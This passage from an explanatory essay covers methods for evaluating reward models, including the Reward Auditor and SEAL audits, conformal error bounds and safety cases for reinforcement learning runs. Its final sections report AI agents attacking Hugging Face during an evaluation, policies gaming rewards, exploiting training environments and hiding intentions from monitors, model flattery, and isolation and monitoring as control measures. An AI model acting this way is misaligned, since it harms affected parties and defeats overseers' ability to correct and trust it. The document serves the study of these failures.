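Suppose one reward model gives every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.49, so it always ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A second gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, but reverses the score at random 10% of the time. On average, it gives correct answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. The expected gap is 0.8 instead of 0.02, so the second model gives an expected gradient 40 times as large despite being less accurate.

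A developer could fix this example by multiplying the first model's scores by 40. But a single multiplier doesn't help if the reward model separates responses clearly on some prompts and barely on others. Training methods that rescale the scores for each prompt can correct this, but they also magnify the reward model's errors on prompts where its scores are close together.

The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on where the responses come from. A reward model may give very different scores to responses from a strong and a weak language model, but nearly the same score to two responses from the same model. Benchmark responses come from many models (20 in RewardBench 2, plus some human writers), so a developer has to measure the variance again on responses from their own policy.

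### Ranking reward models by how far a policy can go

A more direct test is to optimise a policy against each reward model and see when quality starts to fall. Malik and colleagues trained policies but reported only the best checkpoint from each set of runs. A reward model whose policy peaks and then collapses can therefore get the same result as one whose policy stays at its peak. Reporting results this way would hide most of the benefit that Bukharin and colleagues got from adversarial training, which mainly reduced the decline after the peak.

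Such a test ranks reward models only for a stated budget. Take two hypothetical reward models whose gold scores follow Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Model A has α = 1.2 and β = 0.6, and model B has α = 1 and β = 0.4. At 2.25 nats, A gives a gain of 1.44 and B gives 1.26. At 25 nats, A's gain has fallen to 1.17, while B's is 1.78. The gains are equal at 7.4 nats, so A is the better choice for a run that stops before that point and B for a run that goes past it.

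This evidence comes closest to supporting the full claim because it includes a policy and a budget. It also takes the most resources to collect, and the result depends on who or what measures true quality. If a gold reward model does the measuring, its mistakes affect the ranking. The result also may not hold for another policy, as the differences between policy sizes in Raychev and colleagues' experiment show.

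### How Reward Auditor tests for a loss of confidence

An audit looks for a particular weakness in a particular reward model. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, use the same basic idea as *reWordBench*, harmless alterations, but add a statistical test. For each preference pair, they calculate the reward model's confidence in the right answer, which is the Bradley-Terry probability

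$$M_i=\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

They then alter the prompt or the responses, calculate the new confidence M′_i, and take the difference ΔM_i = M_i − M′_i. Comparing each pair with its own altered version removes variation caused by some pairs being harder than others.

Confidence can fall without any change in accuracy. Suppose the reward model's confidence on five pairs is 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75 before an alteration and 0.85, 0.88, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.60 afterwards. Every value is above 0.5, so accuracy is 100% both times, but average confidence has dropped from 0.82 to 0.73. The audit measures the size of the drop by dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

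$$\hat e=\frac{\overline{\Delta M}}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta M)}$$

This is Cohen's d for paired samples. In the example it is 0.09/0.091, or about 1.

Next comes a permutation test. If the alteration had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the auditor can flip the signs at random and see how often chance alone produces a drop at least as large. The five differences are 0.10, 0.02, 0.20, −0.02 and 0.15, and there are 32 ways to assign their signs. Three of these give a total at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 3/32, or 9.4%, and the drop is not significant. With 20 pairs showing the same pattern, the p-value would be below 0.1%. For larger samples, the auditor draws B random sets of signs, counts the number c that do at least as well as the real data, and uses

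$$\hat p=\frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the p-value from ever being zero.

Zang and colleagues use ten alterations. Five change the prompt, for example by adding typos or a random web link. The other five change the responses by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, adding Markdown formatting, translating it, or combining the last three. If nothing were wrong and the tests were independent, ten tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The audit therefore limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses it reports.

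The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the ten p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 · k/10, and reports the effects with the k smallest p-values as real. Zang and colleagues divide the limit for each test by the estimated probability that the alteration has no effect, so the limit is looser for tests in a group where real effects seem common.

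### What the audit found in 26 reward models

The team audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench. On its chat questions, confidence fell significantly for 22 models under at least one alteration of the responses, and for 15 of these it also fell significantly under at least one alteration of the prompt. (The paper's text reports that 21 models failed on both kinds of alteration, but its table supports 15.) Translation caused a significant drop in 22 models, and synonyms did so in 20. Six of the audited models are also among the top models on RewardBench 2, and the two evaluations give very different impressions of them.

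| Reward model | RewardBench 2 average | Significant drops (of 10) | Largest drop (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.1 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 78.4 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 27B | 75.8 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 27B, version 0.2 | 75.3 | 0 | 0.19 |
| URM, Llama 8B | 73.9 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | 73.1 | 8 | 0.46 |

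The RewardBench 2 leader that TOMPA's gibberish fooled had six significant drops. Neither version of Skywork-Reward 27B had any, yet it was the model that Bukharin and colleagues fooled most thoroughly. A reward model can evidently keep its confidence under ten prepared alterations and still be vulnerable to a search for errors.

The test is much better at showing that a weakness exists than at showing that there is none. A reward model fails only if the drop is both statistically significant and larger than a chosen margin, so a smaller sample makes it easier to pass. The published effect sizes and significance levels mostly fit a sample of about 130 pairs. With that many, the audit would detect a true effect size of 0.15 only about half the time, even before the correction for multiple tests. To support an assurance claim, the test must instead pass a reward model only if the data rule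 out a drop larger than the margin. A reward model with an observed effect of 0.05 on 130 pairs would then fail against a margin of 0.15, because the upper 95% confidence limit would be about 0.19.

The correction also makes the significance of each result depend on the other tests. Version 0.2 of the 27-billion-parameter model had four drops of between 0.17 and 0.19, and none counted as significant. A drop of 0.17 did count as significant for a smaller Skywork model, most likely because that model also had several larger drops.

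The effect size is also hard to translate into practical harm. Zang and colleagues define suitability by the average loss of confidence, but compare the margin with that loss divided by its standard deviation. A drop of 2 percentage points can therefore have the same effect size as a drop of 20. The audit also ignores increases in confidence. Lengthening the responses raised the RewardBench 2 leader's confidence by 0.38 standard deviations, and adding formatting raised it by 0.49. These increases may be harmless, since fuller versions of both answers can make the better one easier to recognise, but they could also mean that length and layout make the reward model more confident for bad reasons.

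The audited models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, and Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in objective domains. This conclusion holds only for the ten alterations they tested, because misleading comments in code caused very large drops in *reWordBench*.

The team also tested whether the audit predicts the results of training. They chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and used PPO to train two policies against each, one on clean data and one on altered data. GPT-4o then compared the two policies. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and its altered-data policy's win rate was −0.881. Choosing only extreme cases inflates this correlation. If every low-risk model did better than every high-risk model but the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average −0.76. The comparison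 also measures only how much the alterations hurt each policy, so a reward model that trained two equally bad policies would score well.

### SEAL's audit of a reward model and its data

Audits can also look for features that a reward model has learned to reward, including ones that nobody wanted. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined a 435-million-parameter OpenAssistant reward model and the 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic on which its developers had trained it. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two were qualities the training was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were possible side effects, such as eloquence and a positive tone. The team then fitted the regression

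$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_{\tau}\,t(\tau)+\text{error}$$

where t(τ) is 1 if text t has feature τ and 0 otherwise, and α_i is a constant for each pair. The coefficient β_τ estimates how many points the feature adds to the score.

They fitted the same regression to an earlier version of the model, which had not been trained on Anthropic's data. Training on that data raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the one for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model had thus learned to favour harmlessness, as intended, while keeping a smaller preference for eloquence. The coefficients depend on the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and the method finds biases only towards features on the list. It could reveal a planted preference for a particular company if the list included mentions of that company, but it would miss a secret trigger word.

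Comparing the two versions pair by pair shows changes that are not visible in overall accuracy. The percentage of pairs ranked as the annotators ranked them rose from 57% to 74%.

| Before and after training on the pairs | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 26% | 74% |
| Right both times | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong both times | 18% | 34% |
| Right, then wrong | 8% | 47% |

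Training corrected about a quarter of the pairs but made the model wrong about another 8%. In total it still disagreed with the annotators on 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on these very labels. (The abstract gives the 26% for those parts of the data where a language model disagreed with the annotators, but the table covers all pairs.)

GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators much less often on the pairs that the reward model got wrong. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that noisy labels partly explain the errors. This is reasonable, but two language models can also make the same mistake, and the agreement rates count ties as disagreements. The audit can flag pairs for people to recheck, but deleting them automatically would risk removing honest judgements that language models tend to miss.

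### Guarantees for a policy that moves

A proof can cover all inputs of a stated kind, not just the sample that a test checks. A robustness certificate is a proof that no edit from a stated set can change a score by more than a stated amount. If an answer has 200 words and each word has five permitted substitutes, about 498,500 versions have at most two changes, and a certificate for those edits would cover them all. It would be stronger evidence of robustness to those edits than a failed attack, which leaves the untested versions in doubt. But the certificate applies only to versions close to the original answer, and a policy can write a completely different one.

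Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can bound a reward model's errors on a policy's typical output. A developer samples m responses from the starting policy and has people rate them on the same scale as the reward model's scores. The chance that the reward model overrates the next response by more than the largest overrating in the sample is at most 1/(m + 1). The method assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed, only that the new response comes from the same source as the sampled ones.

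Optimisation breaks this last condition, but for best-of-n the damage is limited. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so the chance of exceeding the limit is at most n/(m + 1). To keep it at 5%, the developer needs

$$m\ge 20n-1$$

rated responses, which is 319 for best-of-16 and 19,999 for best-of-1,000. The developer could then subtract the largest observed overrating from the selected response's score and be 95% sure that its true quality is at least that high. The result is of little use if one of the rated responses was badly overrated, because that single error sets the limit.

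A KL budget gives no comparable protection. A policy within 10 nats of its starting point can give a bad response 5% of the time even if the starting policy gave it only once in about 10⁸⁸ attempts. No feasible sample from the starting policy could reveal such a response in advance. Reinforcement learning would be very unlikely to find it either, but the KL bound doesn't account for how training searches. The regret bounds of Huang and colleagues have the same difficulty, because the coverage coefficient can become enormous.

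A guarantee is far easier to get after training has stopped. If people rate 1,000 random responses from the final policy on a scale from 0 to 1, then with 95% confidence the true average rating is no more than 0.04 below the sample average. If none of the 1,000 responses is dangerous, the policy's overall share of dangerous responses is at most 0.3%, with the same confidence. Neither figure depends on the reward model. A developer who tests 20 checkpoints this way and picks the best needs a margin of 0.055 instead of 0.04, because the best result may be partly due to luck.

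These limits apply to raters' judgements of responses to similar prompts, so they don't cover mistakes that the raters share or changes in how people use the model. A developer also can't use them to establish beforehand whether a training run will be safe, which matters if the policy can do damage while it is still training.

### Safety cases for training runs

Developers in safety-critical industries usually write a safety case rather than rely on a single proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety probably infeasible, but it still wants a clear argument that others can check, ideally ending in a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

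On 28 September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI proposed using safety cases before deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

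*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes several guidelines on reward signals. Developers should avoid rewarding hacks, check training datasets with AI agents and by hand, and tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Developers should also withhold the policy's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the policy doesn't learn to hide its intentions from the systems that monitor it. DeepSeek's safety model for R1, by contrast, scored the reasoning as well as the answer.

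These are sensible rules for building graders, but following them would not establish how much optimisation a grader can withstand. If a policy can use two exploits and the grader detects only one, the penalty for exploits will discourage that one while training continues to reward the other. A safety case would therefore need an estimate of how many exploits the grader misses, which the developer can't get from the grader's own verdicts.

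According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the proposal also requires someone outside the group that wrote the safety case to write a dissenting report, and the training team must respond to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by changing or resampling parts of the training, and OpenAI should publish the conclusions. Such experiments would provide the comparison missing from OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o's flattery.

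OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, three days after publishing the proposal, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process already in use. It also said that OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training because it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. If containment works, an error in a reward model can do less damage before someone notices it, but the error still shapes the policy that eventually leaves containment.

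Outside assessors have begun to examine what training rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It will have access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of interventions. It plans to publish a report on training incentives, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
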